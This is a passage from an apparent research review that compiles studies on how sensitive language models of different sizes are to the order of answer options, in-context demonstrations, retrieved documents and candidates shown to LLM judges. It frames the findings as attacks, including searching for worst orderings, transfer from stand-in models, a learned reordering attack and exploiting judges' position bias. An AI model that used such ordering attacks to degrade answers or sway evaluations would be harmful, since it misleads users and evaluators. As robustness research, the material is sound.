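| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 points | 6.2 points |
| Qwen3-30B (mixture of experts) | 8.6 points | 19.8 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 points | 3.4 points |
| Qwen3-235B (mixture of experts) | 12.1 points | 10.1 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (685B) | 1.6 points | 10.1 points |
| DeepSeek-V4 (1.6T) | 8.1 points | 7.2 points |
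| GPT-5.2 (size undisclosed) | 3.6 points | 2.2 points |

Li and colleagues conclude that scaling up "can significantly mitigate this issue". The smallest model's results support this, since its gap is more than twice that of Qwen3-8B without demonstrations and nine times as large with them. Above 8 billion parameters, the gap for direct answers shows no steady trend with size. Qwen3-235B has nearly twice the gap of Qwen3-8B without demonstrations, and DeepSeek-V4 has five times the gap of the smaller DeepSeek-V3.2.

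Across the seven models of known size, tested without demonstrations, the rank correlation between size and the gap is about −0.36. It would be −1 if the gap fell with every increase in size, and 0 if the two were unrelated. Excluding Qwen3-1.7B changes it to 0.03. Seven models are too few to establish a weak trend, so scale may still have some effect in this range, but these results don't show one.

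Comparing only the three dense Qwen3 models avoids one complication, since mixture-of-experts models have two parameter counts. From the smallest model to the largest, the gaps are 15.3, 6.6 and 7.8 points without demonstrations, and 56.9, 6.2 and 3.4 points with them. Only the gap with demonstrations shrinks with each increase in size.

Chance probably doesn't explain the irregularities, because each run covered about 14,000 questions. The prompt has a large effect, however. Adding five demonstrations moved DeepSeek-V3.2 from the smallest gap in the table to one of the largest. Li and colleagues suggest that the correct letters in the demonstrations may be unevenly distributed, which would teach a model to expect certain letters. Their broader conclusion also draws on runs in which the models reasoned before answering, where most of the gaps were smaller.

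None of these figures measures accuracy with the options in their worst order. Llama 2 70B had a gap of 5.0 points, smaller than the direct-answer gaps of Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V4, yet a search for the worst order still removed half its correct answers. GPT-5.2's gap of 3.6 points shows that an attacker who doesn't search would gain little by moving the correct answer to a fixed slot, but not how many questions the model would get wrong if the attacker did search.

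### Smaller drops, but a similar share of the errors

To get baselines for a redesigned model, Egressy and Stühmer measured worst-order accuracy on ordinary models newer than Llama 2. They trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on about 10,000 general instructions, then on each test's training questions. The prompts listed the options without letters and the models answered in words, so a preference for the letter A could not affect the results.

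PIQA, which tests practical common sense with two options per question, gives the simplest result. The last row shows the drop divided by the average error rate.

| Llama on PIQA | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-order accuracy | 79.6% | 86.9% | 90.8% |
| Worst-order accuracy | 71.3% | 81.7% | 86.3% |
| Absolute drop | 8.2 points | 5.2 points | 4.5 points |
| Drop as a share of errors | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.49 |

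With only two orderings, a model can answer each question correctly in both, one, or neither. The 1B model was wrong in both on 12.2% of the questions and right in only one on 16.5%. For the 8B model, those figures were 4.7% and 9.0%. Errors in both orders fell by 62% and errors in only one order fell by 45%, so order accounts for a slightly larger share of the remaining errors. That share rose from 0.40 to 0.49, but the result comes from a single random seed, so it is safer to say that the share did not fall.

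Two other tests gave similar results. On SocialIQA, the drop shrank from 9.1 to 7.1 to 6.9 points as model size increased, while its share of the errors was 0.32, 0.32 and 0.36. On CommonsenseQA, where the researchers tried 24 of the 120 orderings, the drop shrank from 10.3 to 6.4 to 6.1 points, and its share of the errors was 0.40, 0.34 and 0.38. In all three tests, most of the reduction in the drop came between 1B and 3B.

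ARC-Challenge was harder for every model. Accuracy dropped by 31.7 points at 1B, 21.1 at 3B and 18.5 at 8B, where it fell from 83.0% on average to 64.5% in the worst order. Divided by the average error rate, the drop rose with model size, from 0.68 to 0.82 to 1.09. This ratio can exceed 1 when a question has 24 orderings, because a question the model gets wrong in only one of them adds very little to the average error rate but counts as fully wrong in the worst-order score.

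The drops also shrank with model size before the models were trained on the individual tests. On PIQA, they were 22.6 points at 1B, 12.3 at 3B and 10.9 at 8B. Gemma, Google's family of open models, showed the same pattern after that training. Its PIQA drop was 6.7 points for the 2B version and 3.4 for the 7B version, while the drop's share of the errors rose from 0.42 to 0.47.

The steady share of errors suggests that these larger models lose fewer points largely because they make fewer errors. There is little sign that option order affects them less on questions that are difficult for them.

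### Frontier models in 2026

No published test appears to have run a 2026 frontier model on every ordering of the answer options in a standard multiple-choice exam and reported its worst-order accuracy. Tamba tested every ordering on four models, but none of them was a frontier model by 2026.

The closest substitute is *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, by Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026). In May 2026 they tested 18 models that accept both text and pictures, and showed each question in six orderings. They tested reordered answer options on MMLU-Pro, CommonsenseQA and a set of mathematical problems with pictures. They counted a question as flipped if the model's chosen option changed at least once.

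| Model | Questions flipped |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B | 79% |
| Qwen3.5-VL 2B | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-VL 4B | 46% |
| Qwen3.5-VL 9B | 40% |
| Qwen3.5-VL 27B | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13% |
| Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 11% |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 9% |

The Qwen3.5-VL series shows the clearest fall with size in any recent test of option order, and the fall continues well beyond 8 billion parameters. Another open family, InternVL3.5, improved much less, from 45% at 4B to 44% at 8B and 40% at 14B. The gap between the open models and the frontier models in the last three rows is harder to interpret, because the frontier models reasoned before answering and their developers do not publish their sizes.

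Paruchuri and colleagues also report a rank correlation of about −0.95 between capability and flips across all 18 models and several kinds of reordering. Some of that correlation is built in, because they estimate capability from the correct answers in the same runs, and a model whose answer changes between orderings can't be right in all of them.

Flips don't always lower accuracy, but the share of flipped questions limits how far it can fall, because a model that gets a question right in one ordering and never changes its answer is right in all six. In the worst of the six orderings, ChatGPT 5.5 can therefore lose at most 9 points, Gemini-Pro 3.1 at most 11 and Claude Opus 4.7 at most 13. These limits are far below the 31.5 points that Llama 2 70B lost on MMLU, but the attacks differ. Six orderings are a small sample for MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options, and a longer search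 could find more failures. However, some of the flips would have happened on a rerun in the same order.

Other recent tests report averages over a few shuffles, which are weak evidence about the worst case. In *MindEdit-Bench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning about photographs, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 34.6% in the original order and 34.7% on average over three shuffles. On one of the six task types, its score fell from 18.3% to 13.3%. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compares accuracy on a law-school entrance exam before and after one fixed shuffle. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) goes further and checks whether answers stay the same through every rotation of the options, but this covers only four of the 24 possible orderings of a four-option question. Its models include GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, but not the leading systems of 2026.

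Reordering only the wrong options can change a model's average accuracy. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) cites an earlier medical test in which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 4–6% after such a shuffle. A random order should be no harder on average than any other arbitrary order, so the original order must have favoured the models. They may have seen the questions in that order during training.

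*Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) examines models that pick one option from a supplied set, and finds that sensitivity to order grows with the number of options. The larger models tended to be more robust, but Mammoth, with 27 billion parameters, lost only about three points less than a model with 2.2 billion on MMLU-Pro and on Mind2Web, a test of web navigation. In web navigation, a model must choose again at every step, so small instabilities accumulate. Mammoth, the most robust model in the earlier tests, kept 88.8% of its average task success at the first step but only 53.8% by the fifth. By the tenth step, nine of the ten models were more likely than not to take a different path when the order of the options changed, and the steadiest one did so 46.6% of the time.

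## Does the order of examples or documents matter less to larger models?

Reordering demonstrations or documents usually harms larger models less than smaller ones. For demonstrations, the benefit of size depends heavily on the task, and models of similar size from different developers can differ more than a small and a large model from the same developer. For documents, the only clear improvement among recent models of known size is between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters.

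### Demonstrations in GPT-2 and GPT-3

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2021), Lu, Bartolo and colleagues compared six early OpenAI models: four sizes of GPT-2, from 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and two of GPT-3, with 2.7 and 175 billion. The models sorted short texts into categories, such as positive and negative film reviews. On nine of the eleven tasks, the prompt contained four labelled examples. The researchers used five different sets of examples and tried all 24 orderings of each. They tested the largest model on only two sets, with 12 orderings of each, because it was expensive to run.

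The table shows average accuracy and its standard deviation for two of the tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and classifying sentences as subjective or objective. The last column averages the standard deviations over the nine tasks with four demonstrations.

| Model | Film reviews | Subjective or objective | Average spread, nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 0.1B | 58.9% ± 7.8 | 52.1% ± 0.7 | 4.8 points |
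| GPT-2 0.3B | 61.0% ± 13.2 | 54.4% ± 7.9 | 7.3 points |
| GPT-2 0.8B | 74.5% ± 10.3 | 56.4% ± 9.1 | 8.4 points |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 66.8% ± 10.8 | 59.7% ± 10.4 | 7.4 points |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 78.0% ± 10.7 | 49.1% ± 2.9 | 6.9 points |
| GPT-3 175B | 93.9% ± 0.6 | 71.2% ± 7.3 | 2.7 points |

The average spread grows up to 0.8 billion parameters and then shrinks. The smallest model looks steady on some tasks only because it can hardly do them. On the second task in the table it scored 52.1%, barely above the 50% baseline of giving the same answer every time, so a bad ordering could hardly lower its score. The largest model had a wider spread than the smallest on three of the nine tasks, and on all three the smallest model scored close to that kind of baseline.

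High accuracy explains part of the largest model's steadiness. It scored above 90% on three of the nine tasks, and its spread on them was at most one point. But its spread was also less than three points on three others where it scored only between 54% and 72%, so size seems to have reduced sensitivity to order beyond the effect of making fewer errors. The subjective-or-objective task is the clearest exception to this steadiness. Lu and colleagues conclude that a larger model can reduce the problem but doesn't guarantee a small spread.

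These figures don't completely isolate the effect of order, because they cover several sets of demonstrations and some of the spread comes from which examples the prompt contained. The largest model's figures are the least certain because they rest on only two sets.

### Searching on a stand-in model

An attacker who can't query the target model might look for a damaging ordering on a smaller, open model and use it on the target. Lu and colleagues found little evidence that this would work. One ordering of four film-review demonstrations gave 88.7% accuracy on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 but 51.6%, about chance, on the 0.8-billion-parameter version. They also ranked all 24 orderings by accuracy on each model, and the rank correlation between the two GPT-3 models was 0.05.

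Because the correlation is near zero, an attacker who used the stand-in's worst ordering would do no more damage to the target, on average, than someone who shuffled the demonstrations at random. Lu and colleagues also tested orderings based on labels alone, such as putting both positive reviews first. They compared all six possible patterns of two positive and two negative labels and again found no consistent ranking across models.

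The figure of 0.05 is weaker evidence than it looks. The largest model's accuracy on film reviews varied by only 0.6 points, or one or two of the 256 test sentences, so the ranking of orderings by its accuracy was probably close to arbitrary. With so little variation, there was hardly any damage that could transfer. The contrast between the two GPT-2 models is more informative because both were sensitive to order, though it covers only one ordering.

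Failed transfer doesn't protect a model that the attacker can query. If a quarter of the orderings damage the target's performance, an attacker who tries five at random will find at least one of them about 76% of the time. A stand-in model might still help the attacker choose which questions to attack. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's results suggested this for answer options, but it may not hold for demonstrations.

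### Why longer prompts are easier to attack

Searching directly on the target model is much more effective. Chen and colleagues got the success rates given earlier, above 50% in one task and above 80% in the other, by trying every ordering on Llama-3-8B. The tasks were writing dialogue replies and answering "why" questions, with 100 prompts each.

Their learned attack came close to those rates without trying every ordering. It uses a small network that takes the demonstrations, the new question and the correct response as input. The network estimates how much harm each swap of two demonstrations would do, then converts these estimates into an ordering. It is trained on the target model's errors, so the attacker needs access to the model's internals. Training takes a lot of computation and each later attack takes little, but the results on GPT-2 and GPT-3 give reason to doubt that a network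 trained on one model would work well against another.

Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B in the ordinary way, as a baseline for their own training method, and tested it on four held-out tasks. The scores below are averages over those tasks.

| Demonstrations | Possible orderings | Average score | Worst-order score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 57.3 | 49.4 |
| 3 | 6 | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| 4 | 24 | 59.7 | 30.6 |
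| 8 | 40,320 | 61.8 | 21.3 |
| 16 | about 2 × 10¹³ | 66.9 | 21.3 |
| 32 | about 3 × 10³⁵ | 67.4 | 19.3 |
| 64 | about 10⁸⁹ | 68.1 | 20.6 |

Adding demonstrations helps both a user whose examples arrive in an arbitrary order and an attacker who can choose the order. Going from two demonstrations to four raises the average score by 2.4 points but lowers the worst-order score by 18.8 points.

The main reason is probably the number of orderings, which rises from 2 with two demonstrations to 24 with four and 720 with six. As with answer options, an attacker with more orderings to choose from will tend to find a more damaging one, even if many are nearly alike.

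A longer prompt might also make the model more sensitive to a given change of order. Lu and colleagues partly controlled for this by adding demonstrations to GPT-2 prompts while testing at most 24 orderings. The spread in scores across orderings stayed high but didn't grow consistently. This suggests that much of the fall in Chen and colleagues' worst-order scores comes from searching through more orderings.

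The levelling-off after eight demonstrations may be misleading. Sixty-four demonstrations can be ordered in about 10⁸⁹ ways, too many to test, so the true worst-order score is probably lower than 20.6.

### Size compared with model family

Chen and colleagues applied the same ordinary fine-tuning to four other models, including two sizes of Llama 2. These are their results with four demonstrations, few enough to test every ordering.

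| Model | Average score | Worst-order score | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58.9 | 19.9 | 66% |
| Llama 2 13B | 65.8 | 33.2 | 50% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.7 | 30.6 | 49% |
| Gemma 7B | 65.0 | 46.5 | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | 66.7 | 50.4 | 24% |

Nearly doubling the size of Llama 2 reduces the relative drop from 66% to 50%. But Mistral 7B, with about half as many parameters as Llama 2 13B, loses half as many points (16.3 against 32.6). The two models have almost the same average score, so ordinary accuracy can't explain the gap. Some other difference in their design or training must matter more here than size.

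The comparison covers only 400 test questions per model, and the details would probably change in a larger test. For example, Llama 2 7B's worst-order score rose from 19.9 with four demonstrations to 25.8 with five, even though the number of orderings grew from 24 to 120. A 16-point difference between two models with similar averages is harder to attribute to chance.

### One ordering for every question

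Some attackers, such as those who supply ready-made demonstrations for other people's prompts, must use the same ordering for every question. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured something close to this in *Order Matters*, using 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and GPT-5-nano, a small version of GPT-5. For each of ten sets of demonstrations, they tried ten random orderings on the same 500 test questions and calculated the standard deviation of accuracy across orderings.

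Larger models were usually a little steadier. In the Qwen2.5 family, the standard deviation was 2.2 percentage points at 0.5 billion parameters, 1.3 at both 1.5 and 3 billion, and 1.2 at 7 billion. In Gemma 2, it fell from 2.0 at 2 billion to 1.2 at 9 billion. Most of the drop in Qwen came between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. A one-point difference is only five questions out of 500.

Llama 3 did not follow the pattern, with figures of 1.8 points at 1 billion parameters, 1.5 at 3 billion and 2.8 at 8 billion. The 8-billion model varied less than the 3-billion one on five of the seven tests, but its standard deviation reached 8.8 points on DBPedia, a test of categorizing encyclopedia entries, and 4.3 on a test about locations in news articles.

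GPT-5-nano had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, about the same as the smallest Qwen model. Llama 3 8B and two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 are more sensitive in the study's own figures, although *Order Matters* describes GPT-5-nano as apparently the most sensitive model. Changing the order of GPT-5-nano's demonstrations affected its accuracy more than replacing them did (2.3 points against 2.0), whereas the reverse was true for most of the other models. The study didn't include the full GPT-5, so this exception is weak evidence about large models.

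These spreads of one to four points are much smaller than the 29 points that Llama-3-8B lost in Chen and colleagues' search with four demonstrations, but the tests differ in their tasks, their scoring and how freely the attacker can choose the ordering. *Order Matters* applies one ordering to all 500 questions, so gains on some questions can cancel out losses on others. Chen and colleagues chose the worst ordering separately for each question. A large model with a small spread in the first kind of test could still do badly in the second.

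A well-chosen ordering can make a big difference in some cases, though. In another experiment, *Order Matters* tried 128 orderings on up to 1,000 practice questions, kept the best one and used it on new questions. On DBPedia, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 32.6% over all the orderings and scored 63.7% with the chosen one, close to the 64.3% possible with hindsight. An attacker could use the same procedure to look for bad orderings.

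The practice questions used to choose an ordering have to come from the task it will be used on. An ordering chosen on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, averaged 14.5% accuracy on the harder MATH collection, where random orderings averaged 14.8% and the best averaged 18.8%. An attacker who supplies demonstrations would therefore need to know which task they will be used for.

### Where the right document sits

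Researchers studying document order have mostly measured the effect of moving the document that contains the answer. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models 2,655 real search queries, each with 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages. Only one passage contained the answer. The others were the passages without the answer that a search system rated most relevant.

Accuracy was usually highest when the right passage came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the difference could exceed 20%. With 20 or 30 passages, the model's accuracy with the right passage in the worst position was below the 56.1% it scored with no passages, so a blind attacker could push accuracy below that level by putting the right passage in the middle.

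A longer context window didn't help. One version of GPT-3.5-Turbo could accept four times as much input as the other, but their accuracy curves were almost identical when the passages fit in both. Liu and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a more capable model, on a subset of the questions because of the cost of the full test. It was more accurate but showed a similar pattern.

Li and colleagues, whose MMLU measurements appeared earlier, repeated this kind of test on current models. They used 20 documents and put the one with the answer in first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last place. Each model answered 500 questions in each of English, Chinese, Arabic and Spanish. The table gives the fixed-position gaps for models that answered without extended reasoning.

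| Model | English | Arabic | Average, four languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 points | 6.7 points | 8.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 points | 2.3 points | 4.1 points |
| Qwen3-30B (mixture of experts) | 2.3 points | 4.3 points | 3.9 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 points | 4.5 points | 3.3 points |
| Qwen3-235B (mixture of experts) | 2.3 points | 5.5 points | 3.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (685B) | 2.1 points | 6.3 points | 3.9 points |
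| DeepSeek-V4 (1.6T) | 2.7 points | 6.2 points | 4.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 (size undisclosed) | 2.1 points | 1.2 points | 2.2 points |

Li and colleagues see the gap shrinking overall as models get larger, with a few outliers. Most of that decrease occurs between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, where the average gap halves. DeepSeek-V4 has the same average gap as Qwen3-8B, despite having 200 times as many parameters. In Arabic, the gap grows with every increase in size from Qwen3-8B to DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5.2 has the smallest average gap, but without its parameter count we can't tell whether size is the reason.

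Many of the English gaps are small enough that chance could explain much of them. Suppose a model is unsure about 100 of the 500 questions and gets each of those right half the time, wherever the document is. Chance would then produce an average gap of about 2.3 points between the best and worst of five positions. When several models have gaps near that size, this test can't show which of them is the most resistant.

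The newer models are very likely steadier, but some of the fall from more than 20% for GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2023 to two or three points in English must come from an easier test. Li and colleagues filled the other 19 places with random documents, which are easy to dismiss, while Liu and colleagues used passages that looked relevant, like those a real search system would return.

Neither test searched for the worst order. Twenty documents can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, and Li and colleagues tried five placements of one document. Small gaps measured with irrelevant documents are weak evidence of what an attacker could do by arranging plausible but misleading ones around the right document.

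### The favoured end differs between families

A blind attacker also has to know which positions a model neglects, and the model's size predicts this poorly. *Position of Uncertainty* (Menschikov, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B, which are almost the same size, on questions in five languages. Each prompt contained one relevant passage, placed first, in the middle or last among randomly chosen ones.

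With plain prompts, Llama did best in all five languages when the relevant passage came first. Qwen did best in three of the five when the passage came last, usually by a small margin. The contrast was sharpest in Hindi, where moving the passage from first to last lowered Llama's accuracy from 72.9% to 64.4% and raised Qwen's from 61.9% to 64.3%.

The effect of position also depends on the length of the input. *HELMET* (2024), a collection of tests for models that read long texts, placed a fact at six evenly spaced depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Most models did best when the fact was near the end. Some, including Llama 3 and Llama 3.2, still tended to favour the beginning, but in long inputs a fact in the middle was often easier to use than one at the start. An attacker who relied on the U-shaped curve from 2023 and moved a document to the middle might therefore improve the answer.

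### Finding an item by its position

Some skills that involve position improve much more with model size than others. In *The Position Curse* (2026), Zhang, Xiong and colleagues asked models to find items in short lists by counting from the start or from the end. On lists of 20 letters, accuracy when counting from the start rose from 22.9% for the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 to 83.9% for the 9-billion-parameter one. When counting from the end, it rose only from 5.8%, about what guessing would give, to 16.1%. The models could count the items in a list, the 9-billion one perfectly, so the trouble wasn't simple counting.

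More capable models made such errors too. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the wrong letter 27% of the time when asked for the second-to-last of four. Reasoning before answering helped the larger open models much more than the smaller ones. It raised the average accuracy of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 mixture-of-experts model from 63% to 94% across four kinds of question about position, though the model still made frequent errors when counting backwards.

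Finding a document by its position is a different ability from ignoring order, and a model could have either one without the other. It matters for reordering when a prompt refers to documents by position. If an operator tells a model to trust only the second-to-last document, it may miscount and trust the wrong one. Referring to each document by a name avoids the need to count.

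## Are more capable models steadier when they judge or choose between candidates?

When a model compares candidates, being listed first (or second, for some models) can win the comparison, so someone usually has a stake in the order. More capable models usually change fewer verdicts when the candidates swap places, but the improvement is uneven. A judge that is steady on one task can be very unsteady on another, and even a strong model can change most of its verdicts when the candidates are nearly alike.

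Peiyi Wang and colleagues showed early on, in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023), that changing the order of two chatbots' answers could change which chatbot the judge ranked higher. Norman, Rivera and Hughes report in *Reliability without Validity* (2026) that the judges in Wang's study and in the one by Shi and colleagues changed 25% to 50% of their verdicts when the answers swapped places.

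In a careless test, this fault can raise a judge's score. RewardBench contains 2,981 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair known to be better. For judges that write out their verdicts, its standard loading program always puts the better answer first, so a judge that always picked the first answer would score 100%. Norman and colleagues shuffled the pairs before using them.

### An audit of 21 judges

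In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine providers at temperature 0. They measured position bias on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 pairs of chatbot replies that human experts had compared. Position bias is the distance between one half and how often a judge picks the first reply, so 0 means no preference for either position and 0.5 is the maximum.

They also counted changed verdicts for 17 of the judges on MT-Bench and JudgeBench. JudgeBench has 350 pairs from fields such as mathematics and coding, labeled by which answer is correct rather than which one people prefer. The table shows 14 of the 21 judges, ordered from smallest to largest position bias.

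| Judge | Position bias, MT-Bench | Changed verdicts, MT-Bench | Changed verdicts, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.004 | 9.5% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.013 | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.015 | 4.1% | 8.5% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
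| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.041 | 12.3% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.094 | 8.8% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |

The top and bottom of the table suggest that capability helps, and JudgeBench scores provide a rough check across the whole group. These scores measure a judge's agreement with the correct labels, adjusted for chance. Their rank correlation with position bias is about −0.61 across all 21 judges. Their rank correlation with changed verdicts on MT-Bench is about −0.54 across the 17 judges with that figure. More capable judges therefore tend to be steadier, with many exceptions.

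Norman and colleagues predicted that three thinking models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, would all have a position bias below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 had two of the four largest biases in the audit. The researchers had switched off reasoning in those two models and limited Gemini 3.1 Pro to 128 reasoning tokens, so the results don't show how the models behave when they reason freely.

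The most striking contrast within a family is between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Flash showing about 60 times the position bias of Pro. But Pro could use up to 128 tokens of reasoning and Flash could use none, so capability alone may not explain the gap.

The audit supports few conclusions about the effect of parameter count. Among four of its open models, Qwen3 (roughly 8 billion parameters) changed 18.9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 36.7% on JudgeBench, Llama 3.3 (roughly 70 billion) changed 7.7% and 25.3%, GPT-oss (roughly 120 billion) changed 5.2% and 11.5%, and DeepSeek V3.2 (roughly 685 billion) changed 8.8% and 18.8%. On both tests, the smallest model was the least steady, but the largest was less steady than GPT-oss. These models come from four developers, so the differences may have little to do with size.

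A judge can also be biased and highly repeatable. Qwen3 8B had the largest position bias of the 21 judges and the highest agreement with itself when Norman and colleagues reran the same prompts (0.992, where 1 is perfect). An evaluator who checked only whether judges repeated their verdicts would have rated it the most reliable. Repeatability also helps an attacker, because an ordering that works once will probably work again.

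### Steadier by one measure and worse by another

The audit's two measures rank OpenAI's models differently. GPT-5.4-mini has a much smaller position bias than GPT-5.4 (0.013 against 0.083), but it changed more of its verdicts on both tests. The mini model would therefore be harder to exploit with a blind attack but easier by trying both orders.

Whether OpenAI's judges became steadier between generations also depends on the measure and the test. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, chance-adjusted agreement on JudgeBench rose from 0.31 to 0.49 to 0.61, but position bias also rose, from 0.045 to 0.053 to 0.083. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, the share of verdicts that changed fell from 18.1% to 10.5% on JudgeBench but rose from 7.8% to 11.4% on MT-Bench.

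The pattern is simpler among Anthropic's models, where Claude Opus 4.6 was steadier than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was steadier than Claude Haiku 4.5, on all three measures in the table. An operator choosing between those three could reasonably expect the more expensive model to be harder to exploit on tasks like these.

Some of the reported position biases look too large. If a judge never declares a tie, each pair whose verdict stays the same when the order is swapped adds one win for the first slot and one for the second. Only changed verdicts can move the first-pick rate away from one half, so the bias can't exceed half the share of changed verdicts. For Qwen3 8B that limit is about 0.095, roughly half the reported bias of 0.192. The reported bias exceeds the limit for nine of the 17 judges.

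Ties are a likely explanation, because MT-Bench allows them. If a judge has no position preference but declares a tie 10% of the time, and ties stay in the total, the first answer wins only 45% of verdicts. That looks like a bias of 0.05. The measure also ignores direction, so a blind attacker couldn't use it to decide whether to seek first or second place. The share of changed verdicts is safer for comparing these judges, although it may include some switches between a win and a tie.

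### Harder comparisons separate the judges

Of the 17 judges, 13 changed more verdicts on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. The average share of changed verdicts rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench, and the weaker judges were often the worst affected. Llama 3.3 70B looked fairly steady on MT-Bench at 7.7%, but its share more than tripled on JudgeBench. GPT-4o mini's rose from 12.7% to 38.0%.

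Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro instead changed a smaller share of their verdicts on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues suggest that some current systems are more stable on harder items than on easier ones, but JudgeBench doesn't seem to have been harder for these two. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with 95.6% of its labels, compared with 84.8% on MT-Bench, where the labels record human preferences and a judge can disagree without making a mistake. The two models probably changed so few verdicts on JudgeBench because they could usually identify the correct answer. Their rates also represent only seven or eight changed verdicts each, out of 350 pairs.

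As with answer options, much of the improvement comes from more capable models making fewer errors. When a judge changes its verdict on a pair with one correct answer, it is right in one order and wrong in the other. Assuming no ties, these pairs therefore add half their share of all pairs to the error rate. By that estimate, they account for about a quarter of Claude Opus 4.6's errors and about half of Qwen3 8B's.

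That could mean order has less influence on the stronger judge even when it is unsure, but the rest of the group doesn't show a steady trend. The estimate is about 53% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the third most accurate judge on JudgeBench by chance-adjusted agreement, and about 38% for Llama 3.3 70B, the second least accurate. Sonnet changes far fewer verdicts than Llama because it makes about a quarter as many errors.

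### Candidates that are nearly alike

A strong judge can still be very sensitive to order when the candidates are nearly alike. In April 2026, Lech Mazur (@LechMazur) announced a benchmark that shows a judge two lightly edited versions of the same story, once in each order. The median judge changed its verdict on 45% of the pairs where it gave a decisive answer. GPT-5.4 changed its verdict on 66%, the most of any judge tested.

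A judge that tossed a coin for each verdict would contradict itself on half of the pairs. GPT-5.4 did so on 66%, which means it was choosing by slot on many of them. If all of its changed verdicts favoured the same slot, a candidate in that slot would win 83% of the time. That is the 66% decided by position plus half of the remaining 34%.

The same model changed only 11.4% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 10.5% on JudgeBench. The main difference is probably how close the candidates were, though the prompts differed too. The order often decided which edit of a story won, but the judge didn't necessarily choose a worse story when it changed its verdict, because the two edits may be equally good.

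Clearer differences between candidates may not make a weaker judge much steadier. In *When the Judge Acts*, Seo (2026) had Qwen3-VL-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that accepts images, choose the best of three or four generated images. Reordering the images changed the model's choice in 62.8% of the sets where human raters' scores for the best and worst image were closest, and in 53.6% of the sets where they were furthest apart.

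A plausible explanation for these results is that greater capability mostly protects comparisons where one candidate is clearly better. Weak judges may be open to manipulation on almost any comparison, and strong judges mainly on close ones. This hasn't been shown directly, because the evidence comes from different models on different tasks. A direct test would give small and large judges from one model family the same pairs, grouped by how close the candidates are.

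### The same judges on another task

Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini were about equally steady on MT-Bench, and Haiku was much steadier on JudgeBench. But *BayesJudge* found GPT-4o mini steadier on pairs of machine-written summaries, with 329 order-dependent cases against Haiku's 908.

The position-bias scores from that study, quoted earlier for two of the judges, can be converted into odds. In its statistical model, the log-odds that a judge prefers the first of two equally good summaries to the second are twice its score, β:

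odds of first over second = e^(2β)

Claude Haiku 4.5 scored −2.35, or odds of about 110 to 1 in favour of the second summary. GPT-4o mini scored −0.57, or about 3 to 1, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored −0.11, or about 1.2 to 1. These odds are simplified because they ignore ties and assume that each judge has the same preference on every pair.

In these results, a judge's general capability was a poor guide to its steadiness on a particular task. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored about twice as high as GPT-4o mini on JudgeBench after adjusting for chance (0.65 against 0.33), but it was far easier to exploit when comparing summaries. The MT-Bench results showed no sign of this weakness.

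The direction of the bias may also depend on the task. In *The Coin Flip Judge*, Yagubyan (2026) asked GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1-mini to compare two chatbot responses to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. GPT-4o mini chose the response labelled A in most runs on 21 questions, which Yagubyan reads as a preference for the first response. GPT-4.1-mini was more balanced, favouring A on 17. In *BayesJudge*, however, GPT-4o mini stuck with the second position in 273 cases and the first in 27.

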